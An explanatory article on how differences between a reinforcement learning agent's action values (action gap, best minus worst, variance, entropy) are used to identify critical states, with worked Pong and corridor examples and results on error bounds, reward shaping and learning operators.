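# Using action-value differences to show which of a reinforcement learning agent's decisions matter

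## What action values are and how their differences are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In each situation, many such agents estimate how much reward will follow from each available action. These estimates are called action values. Researchers who want to understand a trained agent often look at the differences between these values in a given situation. The choice of action seems to matter when the values are far apart and to make little difference when they are nearly equal.

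For example, in the video game Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player who misses the ball gives the opponent a point. In 2015 Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play from little more than the screen image and the score, and trained a separate copy on each of 49 Atari games, including Pong. The network has one output for each action, so a single pass over the image yields all the action values. In one Pong rally, the ball is moving toward the agent's paddle but is still some distance away, and every action has a value of about 0.7. Moments later the ball is close. The value of "up" is still high, but the value of "down" has dropped to −0.9, because an agent that moves down now will miss the ball and lose the point. The agent presses "up" and returns the ball, and the values climb until the ball reaches the far edge of the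 screen, where the values of all the actions reflect the point the agent is about to score.

The values are therefore close together early in this rally, because the agent still has time to correct a wrong move, and again at the end, because the point is already won and no move can change that.

### Values, policies and estimates

A state is the agent's description of its situation; for DQN it is a stack of four recent frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. After every action the agent receives a numerical reward. In Pong, the reward is 1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It may specify one action for each state or give each action a probability, π(a|s).

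Most agents give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. DQN uses a γ of 0.99, so a point ten decisions away counts for about 0.90 and a point a hundred decisions away for about 0.37.

With these pieces the action value has an exact definition. It is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows policy π from then on:

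Q^π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then π ]

The state value V^π(s) is the same expectation when the policy picks the opening action too, which makes it the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The advantage is what remains when one subtracts the state value from the action value:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Suppose a Pong policy chooses "up" 90% of the time and "down" 10% of the time, and the action values are 0.80 for "up" and −0.90 for "down". The state value is then 0.63, and the advantages are 0.17 for "up" and −1.53 for "down". The advantages differ by 1.70, as do the action values, because the same state value is subtracted from both. The difference between two actions' values can therefore be calculated from their advantages alone.

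Because the definition says "from then on", Q^π(s,a) is the value of pressing a button once and then returning to normal play. "Up" and "down" have almost the same value while the ball is far away because the policy can undo a single wrong press on the next move. Several wrong presses in a row would have a different effect, which the action values in that one state do not measure.

The definition also leaves open which policy the agent returns to. One candidate is the agent's own policy, faults included. Another is the best possible policy, and the action values that belong to it carry the symbol Q*:

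Q*(s,a) = max over π of Q^π(s,a)

Which states count as critical, meaning that the choice of action strongly affects the outcome, can depend on whether the values are computed for the agent's own policy or for optimal play (Q*). Imagine a Pong agent that never learned to return steep shots. A move that leads to a steep shot would probably lose it the point, so its own-policy values would differ sharply between that move and a safer one. A perfect player returns steep shots easily, so the same two moves have nearly equal values under Q*. If the agent already plays perfectly, the two sets of values are the same.

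Papers on critical states are not always tidy about this. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the own-policy symbol Q^π, but their formula assumes the best action at every later step, which is the definition of Q*. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define Q^π in the own-policy sense and then take their numbers from a DQN. The DQN training rule moves the estimate for a state and action towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. It aims at Q*, even though the agent acts partly at random while it trains. (In DeepMind's own tests the trained agent still took a random action one time in twenty, so the game on the screen did not quite follow the policy to which the values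 refer.)

For any policy, the true value of an action is a fact about the agent and its environment. One can approximate it by returning to the same state many times, taking the action, following the policy from there and averaging the rewards. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout. The network outputs a learned estimate of the true value, which can be wrong. The DQN rule trains each estimate partly on other estimates, so an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

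Errors in the network's action values change the differences between them only if the errors differ between actions. If the network puts every action in a state 0.2 too high, the differences are still correct. If it puts only "down" 0.2 too high, the value of "up" minus the value of "down" comes out 0.2 too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which tested whether DQN overestimates action values in practice, similarly says that overestimates can damage the resulting policy when they are not uniform.

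### Five ways to measure the difference

In practice, researchers apply all of the following measures to learned estimates. Four use the action values, and policy entropy uses the policy's probabilities.

The action gap is the best action value minus the second best:

action gap = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)

Here a₁ is the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, and a₂ is the action with the second-highest. The gap is the estimated value the agent would lose by taking a₂ instead of a₁, so a large gap means that every other action is estimated to be much worse than the best one. The gap also depends on which actions the environment's designers chose to include. Suppose a controller offers both "up" and "up with the fire button held", and the fire button does nothing. Then the gap is zero in every state where moving up is best, no matter how close the ball is.

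State importance is the best action value minus the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The difference between the highest and lowest action values in a state measures how much expected return the agent would lose by taking the worst action next instead of the best. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, justify the measure by noting that in games, sometimes one move wins or loses the game and sometimes any move is acceptable. A single very bad action can raise the measure, even if no competent agent would take it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, adopt the same formula and list its sensitivity to the number of possible actions as a significant limitation. For example, in Pac-Man, a maze game used in both papers, a crossing offers more moves than a corridor, so it is more likely to include a very bad one.

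Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one:

best minus mean = max Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s,a)

where |A| is the number of actions. The result is the expected loss if the agent picks one action blindly, with equal chances for each, and then plays on as before. It resembles an advantage, except that the yardstick is a random choice where the advantage has the policy's usual behaviour. Huang and colleagues count a state as critical when this number exceeds a threshold. Their example is a self-driving car on a motorway. With no other vehicle nearby, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side; when the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once.

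Variance takes every action into account:

variance = (1/|A|) Σ (Q(s,a) − mean)²

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues use the variance of a state's action values, which describes their overall spread, to measure what they call criticality. One drawback is that variance is in squared units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies it by a hundred. Another is that it doesn't show whether the spread comes from a good action or a bad one. A state with values of 1, 0 and 0, where one action is good, has the same variance as a state with values of 1, 1 and 0, where one action is bad. State importance is also the same for both states, but best minus mean is 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

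Policy entropy leaves the action values aside and looks at the probabilities with which the policy acts:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action in a state and highest when all actions are equally likely. Low entropy means that the policy strongly favours a few actions, and Huang and colleagues offer this as an alternative definition of a critical state. The definition applies to agents that have no action values, and it handles continuous actions such as steering angles, which a value-based measure must first divide into a finite list. A cruder measure than entropy subtracts the lowest action probability from the highest.

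An agent can strongly favor one action even when the choice makes no difference. Huang and colleagues point out that training for reward alone may produce an almost deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical by the entropy measure. They therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The agent then has a reason to favor one action only where doing so yields more than the bonus. Even so, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy may learn to collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as action clipping. If a simulator cuts every command off at some limit, a policy can scatter its commands beyond the limit and gain entropy without changing what happens.

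None of these measures has a natural cut-off. Torrey and Taylor report that each of their trained agents had its own range of state importance. A threshold of 100 might make sense in their version of Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns 200 points, but it would exclude every state in Pong, where a point counts for 1. The measures are therefore much more reliable for comparing two states of one agent than for comparing two agents.

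### The same four states under each measure

An invented example with three actions shows how much the measures can differ. Calculating entropy requires a policy, so the entropy column uses an assumed one in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/0.5). This favours better actions without excluding worse ones. The logarithm is natural, so the maximum entropy for three actions is 1.10.

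| State | Action values | Best minus second best | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.70, 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.80, −0.60, −0.70 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.75, 0.74, −1.00 | 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| D | −0.95, −0.96, −0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.10 |

State B is like the Pong rally with the ball at the paddle, where one action saves the point and the others lose it. State C is more like a car that can safely keep its lane or move left but must not swerve right into a wall. Best minus worst ranks C above B (1.75 against 1.50), and so does variance. Best minus mean ranks B above C (0.97 against 0.59), and so does entropy, for which a lower value means a more critical state. The action gap also ranks B higher, at 1.40, and puts C, at 0.01, almost level with the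 harmless state A.

Both rankings are valid. A fault that replaced the agent's action with a random one would do more harm on average in B, while an attacker who could choose the replacement could do more harm in C. Someone who wonders why the agent kept its lane in C instead of moving left needs the action gap, because only it shows that the choice between those two actions made almost no difference. Two papers can use the term "critical states" for different moments of the same game, so it is worth checking their formulas before comparing their results.

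State D is the most likely to mislead, because its differences are as small as those of A and every measure in the table gives the two states similar scores. In A the agent does well whichever action it takes, but in D it has already lost, as when the ball has passed the paddle but not yet left the screen. Only the level of the values distinguishes the two, with a state value of about 0.70 in A and about −0.96 in D. A supervisor who used value differences alone to decide when to look at the screen would skip both states, but would presumably have wanted to know about D. The decision that led to D came earlier, in a state where a single action could still change the outcome.

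### From advice to explanation

Torrey and Taylor trace the difference between the best and worst action values to Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a dissertation from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Clouse used it to roughly gauge how confident a still-learning agent was in a state, not to explain agents to people. If a beginner's values are all alike, that may only mean that it has not yet learned which action is better.

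Torrey and Taylor applied the same formula to a different agent's values. In their set-up, an agent that has mastered a task teaches another that is starting from nothing. The teacher watches the student and may suggest an action only a fixed number of times. Under a rule they call importance advising, it gives advice only when I(s), computed from its own fully learned values, reaches a threshold. They argue that when the teacher has finished learning, I(s) indicates the importance of the state better than it indicates anyone's confidence. The argument depends on that condition, because the values of a teacher that is still learning are unreliable, which makes I(s) closer to a measure of what the agent knows so far.

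Their two test tasks show that state importance can vary even when no single decision settles the outcome. In Pac-Man, state importance peaked periodically, as expected in a game where one wrong turn can end the episode. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a slope and loses one point for every step. No single move wins or loses that task, but state importance still rose and fell regularly through the episode.

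*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016) extended the teacher-student framework to settings where a person helps to train the agent, and treated the teacher's attention, like communication, as something to use sparingly. Amir and Amir then used the measure to help people observing an agent. Their program HIGHLIGHTS uses the difference between a trained agent's own best and worst action values to pick moments for a short summary of its play. In the same year, Huang and colleagues wanted to help a passenger or a supervisor judge how far to trust a robot. The variance measure developed separately. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues trace it to a 2019 paper by Spielberg and Azaria on adjusting a learning algorithm from state to state, and to a 2020 paper by Karino and co-authors on when an agent should explore. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues also tracked the variance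 during training, and in some of their agents it shrank around dangerous spots while the agents maintained their scores.

Value differences had to meet a higher standard once they were used for explanation rather than advice. A teacher whose values are slightly wrong wastes some of its advice, but the student may still learn well. A person who reads a value difference as an explanation takes it as a claim about the agent and its world, and any of that claim's three parts can be wrong on its own.

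In the Pong rally, the choice matters if pressing "down" really loses the point. That depends on the game and on the policy that plays on afterwards, and one can test it by making the agent press "down" and recording the reward.

The agent's estimates of action values may be wrong. For example, the network might give "down" a value of −0.9 when the paddle could still recover, or 0.7 when it could not. Comparing the estimates with measured returns tests their accuracy.

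An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the action, and a value estimate can be accurate without having produced the agent's choice. DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its estimates do determine what it does, but only through their order. Halving every difference between them would leave its choices unchanged. The link is looser in an actor-critic agent, where the actor chooses the actions and a separate critic estimates the values. The critic shapes the actor during training, but the actor can run without it afterward.

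## What the mathematics says a value difference can show

An agent's value estimates can be wrong and still put the right action first, provided the errors are small compared with the gap between the actions. Write Q̂ for an estimate and Q for the true value. Suppose that every estimate in a state lies within e of the truth, and that the greedy action a₁ has an estimate more than 2e above that of every other action b. Then

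Q(s,a₁) ≥ Q̂(s,a₁) − e > Q̂(s,b) + e ≥ Q(s,b)

At worst, the estimate for a₁ is e too high and the estimate for b is e too low. If the estimate for a₁ is higher by more than 2e, its true value is also higher, so the greedy action is the best one.

In the four-state example above, state B has estimates of 0.80, −0.60 and −0.70. The gap is 1.40, so the first action is best as long as every estimate is off by less than 0.70. In state C, with estimates of 0.75, 0.74 and −1.00, errors of 0.005 put the order of the first two actions in doubt, but errors would have to reach 0.875 before the third action could be as good as the first. The values in state C are therefore good evidence against the third action, swerving into the wall, but almost no evidence about which of the two safe actions is better.

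If each estimated action value is within e of the true value, the estimated difference between two actions is within 2e of the true difference. When e is 0.1, for example, an estimated difference of 0.3 means the true difference is between 0.1 and 0.5. If the agent picks the wrong action, that action's true value is at most 2e below the best action's, because the agent picked it for having an estimate at least as high.

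If the values are those of the agent's own policy π, the guarantee identifies only the best action to take once before returning to π. Applying the guarantee also requires a number for e. Rollouts can provide one for a few states, but errors vary from state to state.

### Why an agent can play well on poor values

The guarantee covers one state at a time. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it implies for performance over a whole task. Practitioners had noticed that agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. In Mountain Car, for instance, an agent with inaccurate values may still reach the top in the fewest possible steps every time.

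Where the gap is large, rough estimates are enough to find the right action. Where it is tiny, the agent may choose wrongly but loses little. The harm comes from gaps small enough for the errors to reverse and still large enough to cost something, so it depends on how common such gaps are. Farahmand's assumption, called action-gap regularity, limits this. For a task with two actions, it requires constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

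P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ζ

The gap here is the true one, and the probability is over the states that an optimal agent visits in the long run. Gaps of exactly zero don't count, since either action is then fine. With c = 1 and ζ = 1, at most 10% of states have a positive gap of 0.1 or less, and at most 1% have one of 0.01 or less. A larger ζ makes small gaps rarer, while ζ = 0 with c = 1 places no restriction on the gaps.

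The bound on lost performance follows in three steps. Let e be the largest error in any estimate. The agent can choose wrongly only where the true gap is at most 2e. Each such choice costs at most 2e. The share of states where this can happen is at most c(2e)^ζ. Multiplying the cost by the share gives

expected loss ≤ C·c·(2e)^(1+ζ)

where C adds up the discounted future and also allows for the fact that an imperfect agent visits different states from an optimal one.

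Classical bounds on the loss grow in proportion to e. When ζ = 1, Farahmand's bound grows in proportion to e², so halving the errors cuts the bound to a quarter. In the form Farahmand compares with the classical bound, C is 1/(1−γ). If γ is 0.99, c is 1 and e is 0.01, Farahmand's bound is 2 when ζ = 0 and 0.04 when ζ = 1.

Farahmand illustrates the effect with a random walk along a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. After k rounds of value iteration, a method that repeatedly recalculates every value from its neighbours, the estimation error had fallen roughly as 0.95^k and the loss in performance roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, a hundred rounds reduce the error to about 0.6% of its starting level and the loss to less than 0.01%. The theorem covers only two actions, and Farahmand leaves open how ζ depends on a task's rewards and dynamics.

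This result is a problem for anyone who wants to read value differences as explanations. A high score is evidence that the agent ranks its actions correctly where the ranking matters. But it is very weak evidence about the sizes of the differences between action values, because a greedy agent chooses actions only by the order of their values.

Work on how quickly agents can learn uses the same quantity. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define the suboptimality gap of an action as V*(s) − Q*(s,a) and write Δ for the smallest positive gap in the task. Regret is how much less total reward a learning agent collects than an optimal agent would over K episodes of H steps each. For tasks whose dynamics are linear in d known features, they prove that one algorithm's expected regret is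 at most of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that on the hardest of these tasks every algorithm has regret of order at least dH³ log K/Δ.

A smaller gap increases the total value an agent loses while learning, even though each mistake loses less. Telling apart two actions whose values differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. Each trial of the worse action loses Δ, so the total loss is on the order of 1/Δ. A trained agent loses little by choosing the worse action when the gap is small, but an agent that is still learning may take a long time to find out which action is better.

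### One wrong step and many

Even an exact value difference measures the effect of only a single deviation from the policy. Suppose an agent is in a long corridor with a goal at one end. The step that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, all other steps earn 0, and γ is 0.99. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight to the goal. From 50 steps away, it makes 49 unrewarded moves before the step that earns the reward, so the value of stepping forward is 0.99^49, or about 0.61.

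If the agent steps backwards instead, it is 51 steps away and has used up a move. It then turns round, as the policy requires, and collects the reward two moves later than it would have done. The difference between the two actions is

0.99^49 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.012

That is about 2% of the value at stake, so the state looks unimportant by any of the value-based measures. But an agent that steps backwards and never turns round loses the whole 0.61. The action values are correct in both cases, because Q(s, back) is the value of stepping back only once.

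*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point with an example about an endless supply of cake. Eating a slice earns an immediate reward of 1 but brings a 50% chance of landing in a permanently bad state. The numbers are chosen so that abstaining is worth 0 and eating is worth −ε, where ε is a small positive number. This −ε is the value of eating one slice and then abstaining forever. Always eating is worth −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is close to −2ε when the discount factor γ is close to 1. The paper calls the optimal action values "inconsistent" because the value of a bad action assumes that the agent takes it now but would not take it again if it returned to the same state.

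To calculate the cost of repeated deviations, one can use the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, state and prove. For an old policy π and a new policy π′ that start from the same state s₀,

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) ], with states and actions drawn from π′

The change in value is the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the path that the new policy follows. The proof writes each advantage as the expected value of r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t). In the discounted sum, the V^π terms from successive steps cancel, except for the first, which leaves the new policy's total discounted reward minus V^π(s₀).

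In the corridor, suppose π walks to the goal and π′ walks away from it forever. After t steps, an agent following π′ is at distance 50 + t, where the advantage of stepping back is −0.99^(49+t) × (1 − 0.99²). Discounting each advantage by a further 0.99^t and summing over all t gives exactly −0.99^49, or about −0.61, which is the full difference in value between the two policies. The largest single advantage in that sum has a magnitude of about 0.012.

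The advantages must come from the states that the new policy visits. Kakade and Langford call attention to the mismatch between these states and the ones the old policy visits. The old policy's advantages can be small everywhere it normally goes and large in places it never reaches. Suppose there is a pit in the corridor at distance 60. An agent at distance 50 that steps back once and then returns never comes near the pit, so the pit doesn't affect the action values at distance 50, even though an agent that kept walking backwards would fall in.

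How much this matters depends on how often the agent deviates. Kakade and Langford analyse a mixed policy that follows π′ with some small probability at each step and π otherwise. The change in performance is approximately that probability times the discounted sum of the advantages of π′ in the states that π visits, with an error that grows with the square of the probability. Differences measured during normal play are therefore a reasonable guide to the harm from rare, isolated faults, but a poor guide to the harm from a persistent fault, such as a stuck control. Measuring the latter requires something like true criticality, which replaces the agent's actions for n steps in a row.

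### Changing the size of a difference without changing the best policy

Action-value differences can change even when the task and its best policy stay the same, sometimes because of arbitrary choices by the designer. We therefore can't assume that they are comparable across agents.

Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every action value and every difference by 100, but the best policy stays the same. The errors grow by the same factor, so the 2e test gives the same result. Adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends raises all the action values equally and leaves the differences unchanged. In a task that can end, however, a bonus for every step may give the agent a reason to prolong the task.

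Another way to alter rewards is potential-based shaping, which designers use to give a learning agent hints along the way. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path the discounted extra rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is bounded and is zero wherever an episode ends. The new action values are therefore Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from every action in a state, which leaves every difference intact, whichever policy the values belong to.

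Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that such shaping preserves the best policy and that no other kind of added reward does so without further assumptions about the task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first of these results to Porteus in 1975.

Shaping does change the level of the values, and in the earlier example only that level distinguished the safe state A from the lost state D. If a designer chose a potential equal to the state values, both levels would be about zero and would no longer distinguish the two states.

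Action-value differences also depend on the length of a time step. An agent that makes a hundred decisions a second commits to each for a tenth as long as one that makes ten, so a single wrong decision does about a tenth as much damage. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that as the step length h shrinks, the action gap shrinks at least in proportion to h, and all the action values in a state approach the state value. Dividing the advantage by h, a correction that dates from Baird's work in the 1990s, removes the effect. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that ordinary Q-learning, the family that includes DQN, fails as h approaches zero, but that a suitably scaled version of Baird's approach does not.

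So small differences may mean only that the agent acts very often. In the simulated bicycle task that Bellemare and colleagues used, each step lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. The rider can fall off, but almost no single decision can matter much.

### The discount factor and uneven gaps

The discount factor γ can change the best policy, for example when the agent must choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. The corridor has only one reward, so the best policy is the same for every γ between 0 and 1, but the action-value differences still depend on γ. At distance D from the goal, the value of stepping backward is lower than the value of stepping forward by γ^(D−1) × (1 − γ²). A backward step wastes two moves whether the agent is next to the goal or 50 steps away. With γ = 0.99, however, the difference is 1.6 times as large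 next to the goal as it is 50 steps away, and with γ = 0.9 it is about 175 times as large.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, came upon this unevenness while asking why agents often learn badly with low discount factors. The usual explanation was that low discounts make the action gaps too small. They tested it on a chain of 50 states in which moving left is always best. When each state had its own separate estimates, learning worked at every discount. When neighbouring states shared features, performance collapsed below some threshold.

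They then multiplied all the rewards by 100, which made every gap a hundred times larger. If small gaps were the problem, this should have helped, but it made no significant difference. Next they added rewards that raised all the action values by 100, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values. If small relative gaps were the problem, this should have hurt, but again little changed.

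Their own hypothesis is that the trouble comes from differences in gap size between states. They measure these differences by taking the base-10 logarithm of every non-zero action gap and calculating the standard deviation across states. For the 50 corridor positions nearest the goal, the standard deviation is 0.06 when γ = 0.99 and 0.66 when γ = 0.9. To remove the differences, they train the agent on the logarithms of values. In the corridor, the gap between logarithms is then 2 log(1/γ) at every distance. Their full method also adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and handles negative rewards separately. On the chain, the agent then learned well with low discount factors too.

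This supports the hypothesis, though the logarithm also changes other things about training besides how even the gaps are. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the usual squared-error training produces similar errors in all states, while the accuracy an agent needs varies with the gap. They say this still needs testing. It would matter in the corridor, where the agent faces the same choice everywhere but, with γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, the 2e guarantee holds only within 22 steps of the goal.

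Using a fixed threshold on the differences to pick out critical states introduces a similar bias. It favours states close to a reward, especially when the discount factor is low. A decision early in an episode can score low even if its consequences are large, because they come much later.

### Learning rules that widen gaps

Bellemare and colleagues deliberately changed the gaps by changing the operator, the rule that turns one set of action values into the next during training. DQN's training approximates the standard operator, the Bellman operator T. Bellemare and colleagues call an alternative operator optimality-preserving if, with exact calculation, it still leads to the right optimal state values and never makes a suboptimal action look optimal. They call it gap-increasing if the differences in value between the best action and the others end up at least as large as under Q*. *Bellman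 operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) still uses both properties as its criteria for a well-behaved operator.

Advantage learning, which they adapted from Baird, has both properties. It subtracts a share α of each action's current shortfall, where α is at least 0 and less than 1:

new Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − α[V(s) − Q(s,a)], with V(s) = max Q(s,a)

The effect on the gaps follows from asking where the values stop changing. Bellemare and colleagues prove that V settles at the true optimum V*, so TQ(s,a) settles at Q*(s,a). The final value of each action therefore satisfies

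Q(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − α[V*(s) − Q(s,a)]

and solving for the shortfall gives

V*(s) − Q(s,a) = [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] / (1 − α)

The difference in value between the best action and any other action becomes 1/(1 − α) times as large, or ten times as large when α = 0.9.

After this change, the value of an action other than the best one no longer predicts reward. Suppose a game lasts for a single point, and the optimal values are 0.80 for "up" and −0.90 for "down". With α = 0.9, the value of "down" becomes −16.2, even though the agent can lose at most 1. The agent plays exactly as well as before, but the difference between the two values grows from 1.70 to 17, so reading it as an amount of reward gives a figure ten times too large.

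The consistent Bellman operator, designed for situations like the cake, multiplies the gaps of different actions by different factors. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, this operator assumes that the agent will take the same action again. This amounts to advantage learning with α equal to γ times the probability of staying in the same state. When γ = 0.99, an action that keeps the agent in the same state 90% of the time has its gap multiplied by about 9, while an action that always moves the agent to a different state keeps its original gap. The operator can therefore change which of two states has the larger gap, which rescaling rewards cannot do.

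An even stranger example is their "lazy" operator, which leaves a value unchanged unless the update would affect the greedy choice. It also leads to an optimal policy, but the values of the worse actions can settle at many different levels. We therefore cannot infer the value differences of an agent trained this way from the fact that it plays optimally.

These effects appear in trained networks too. Bellemare and colleagues replaced only DQN's learning rule and compared the agents on 60 Atari games. Advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 games and worse on one. They also ran the networks on the same recorded episode of *Space Invaders*, and those trained with the new operators had markedly larger action gaps and lower state values. Because the states were identical, the larger gaps came from the learning rule, not the game.

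The table applies these changes to the corridor. Walking to the goal is the best policy in every row.

| Version of the corridor | Cost of one backward step at distance 50 | Cost at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Rewards multiplied by 100 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Ten short steps in place of each step | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.19 |
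| Advantage learning, α = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

For the short steps, the discount per unit of distance is still 0.99. Only changing γ alters the ratio between the two columns, so the other rows would all give the same figure for how much more one position matters than the other.

### When action probabilities reveal value differences

The size of a value difference can be recovered from the behaviour of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning agents. Their training adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step, where the temperature τ sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. Huang and colleagues used one such algorithm, soft actor-critic.

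In a given state, the best policy for such an agent maximises

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)]

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. A sliver added to action a contributes Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) − τ per unit of probability, so this quantity must be the same for every action. Setting it equal for actions a and b gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = τ log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)]

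The difference between two actions' values in a state is the temperature times the log of the ratio of their probabilities. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the equivalent formula π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ], and *S²AC* (2024) gives a fuller derivation.

If an optimal agent of this kind presses "up" 90% of the time and "down" 10% of the time, and the temperature τ is 0.5, the two action values differ by 0.5 × log 9, or 1.10. If τ were 0.05, the same behaviour would give a difference of 0.11. State importance is τ times the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions, so one can calculate it without the critic.

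The identity assumes the agent has learned the optimal policy. At the start of training, a policy may give every action the same probability. The formula would then make every difference zero, even in states where one action loses the point. Nachum and colleagues prove that if a policy and its state values satisfy the relation behind the identity for every state and action, both must be optimal. An agent that has not finished learning must therefore violate that relation somewhere.

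A match between the probabilities and the agent's own estimates is less informative. Nachum and colleagues also describe an agent that calculates its probabilities from its estimated values using this formula, so the two always match, however bad the estimates are. In an agent with a separate actor and critic, a mismatch shows that at least one of them is not optimal, but a match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

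Even at the optimum, these values differ from the action values defined earlier because they include the bonuses the agent expects to collect later for acting randomly. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) therefore distinguishes "soft" values from standard ones. At temperature τ, a state with n equally good actions is worth an extra τ log n. If two routes earn the same reward, but one leads to a crossing with four equally good exits and the other to a corridor with a single way forward, the crossing is worth 0.69 more at a temperature of 0.5. Part of a soft value difference can therefore be a preference for keeping options open.

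The formula also requires the right temperature, which many recent algorithms adjust automatically during training, as *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes. As the temperature approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best action (if there is only one). The probabilities then show which action is best but not by how much.

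## How errors in learned values distort the differences

A network can estimate the value of every state accurately and still get the differences between actions badly wrong. The actions in a state usually share most of their value, and the differences between them can be tiny. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, a trained agent had an average state value of about 15 and an average action gap of about 0.04 (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A 1% error in one action's value would be about 0.15, almost four times the gap.

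DQN's training rule reduces the squared error of each action value and has no separate term for the differences between them. Suppose state values vary with a standard deviation of 5, and each state has two actions, one worth 0.02 more than the state's average and the other 0.02 less. A network that gave both actions the average would account for more than 99.99% of the variance in the action values, but the difference between its two action values would be zero in every state.

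The opposite can also happen, because errors that two actions share cancel when one subtracts their values. Suppose each estimate's error has a standard deviation of s, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two actions. The error in their difference then has a standard deviation of

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors in two action values each have standard deviation s, the error in their difference has standard deviation 1.41s when they are independent, but only 0.45s when their correlation is 0.9. Some correlation is likely in a network like DQN, whose action values all come from the same hidden layers. An error in how those layers represent the state of the game can shift all the values together, and this shared shift cancels when one value is subtracted from another. Errors specific to each action remain. The 2e guarantee covers the worst case, so it is too cautious when errors mostly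 move together.

### False importance from noise

Suppose all the actions in a state have the same true value, but the agent's estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. One estimate will still be the highest and another the lowest, so the measures will show a difference even though the choice doesn't matter. The table gives the average result for each value-based measure.

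| Measure | 4 equal actions | 18 equal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 2.06s | 3.64s |
| Best minus mean | 1.03s | 1.82s |
| Best minus second best | 0.73s | 0.47s |
| Variance | 0.75s² | 0.94s² |

With more actions, the highest and lowest value estimates are further apart, while the top two are closer together. Noise alone therefore makes an environment with 18 actions look 77% more important than one with four when importance is measured as the best value minus the worst, but less important when it is measured by the action gap, the difference between the top two values. Of the three measures, variance changes least with the number of actions.

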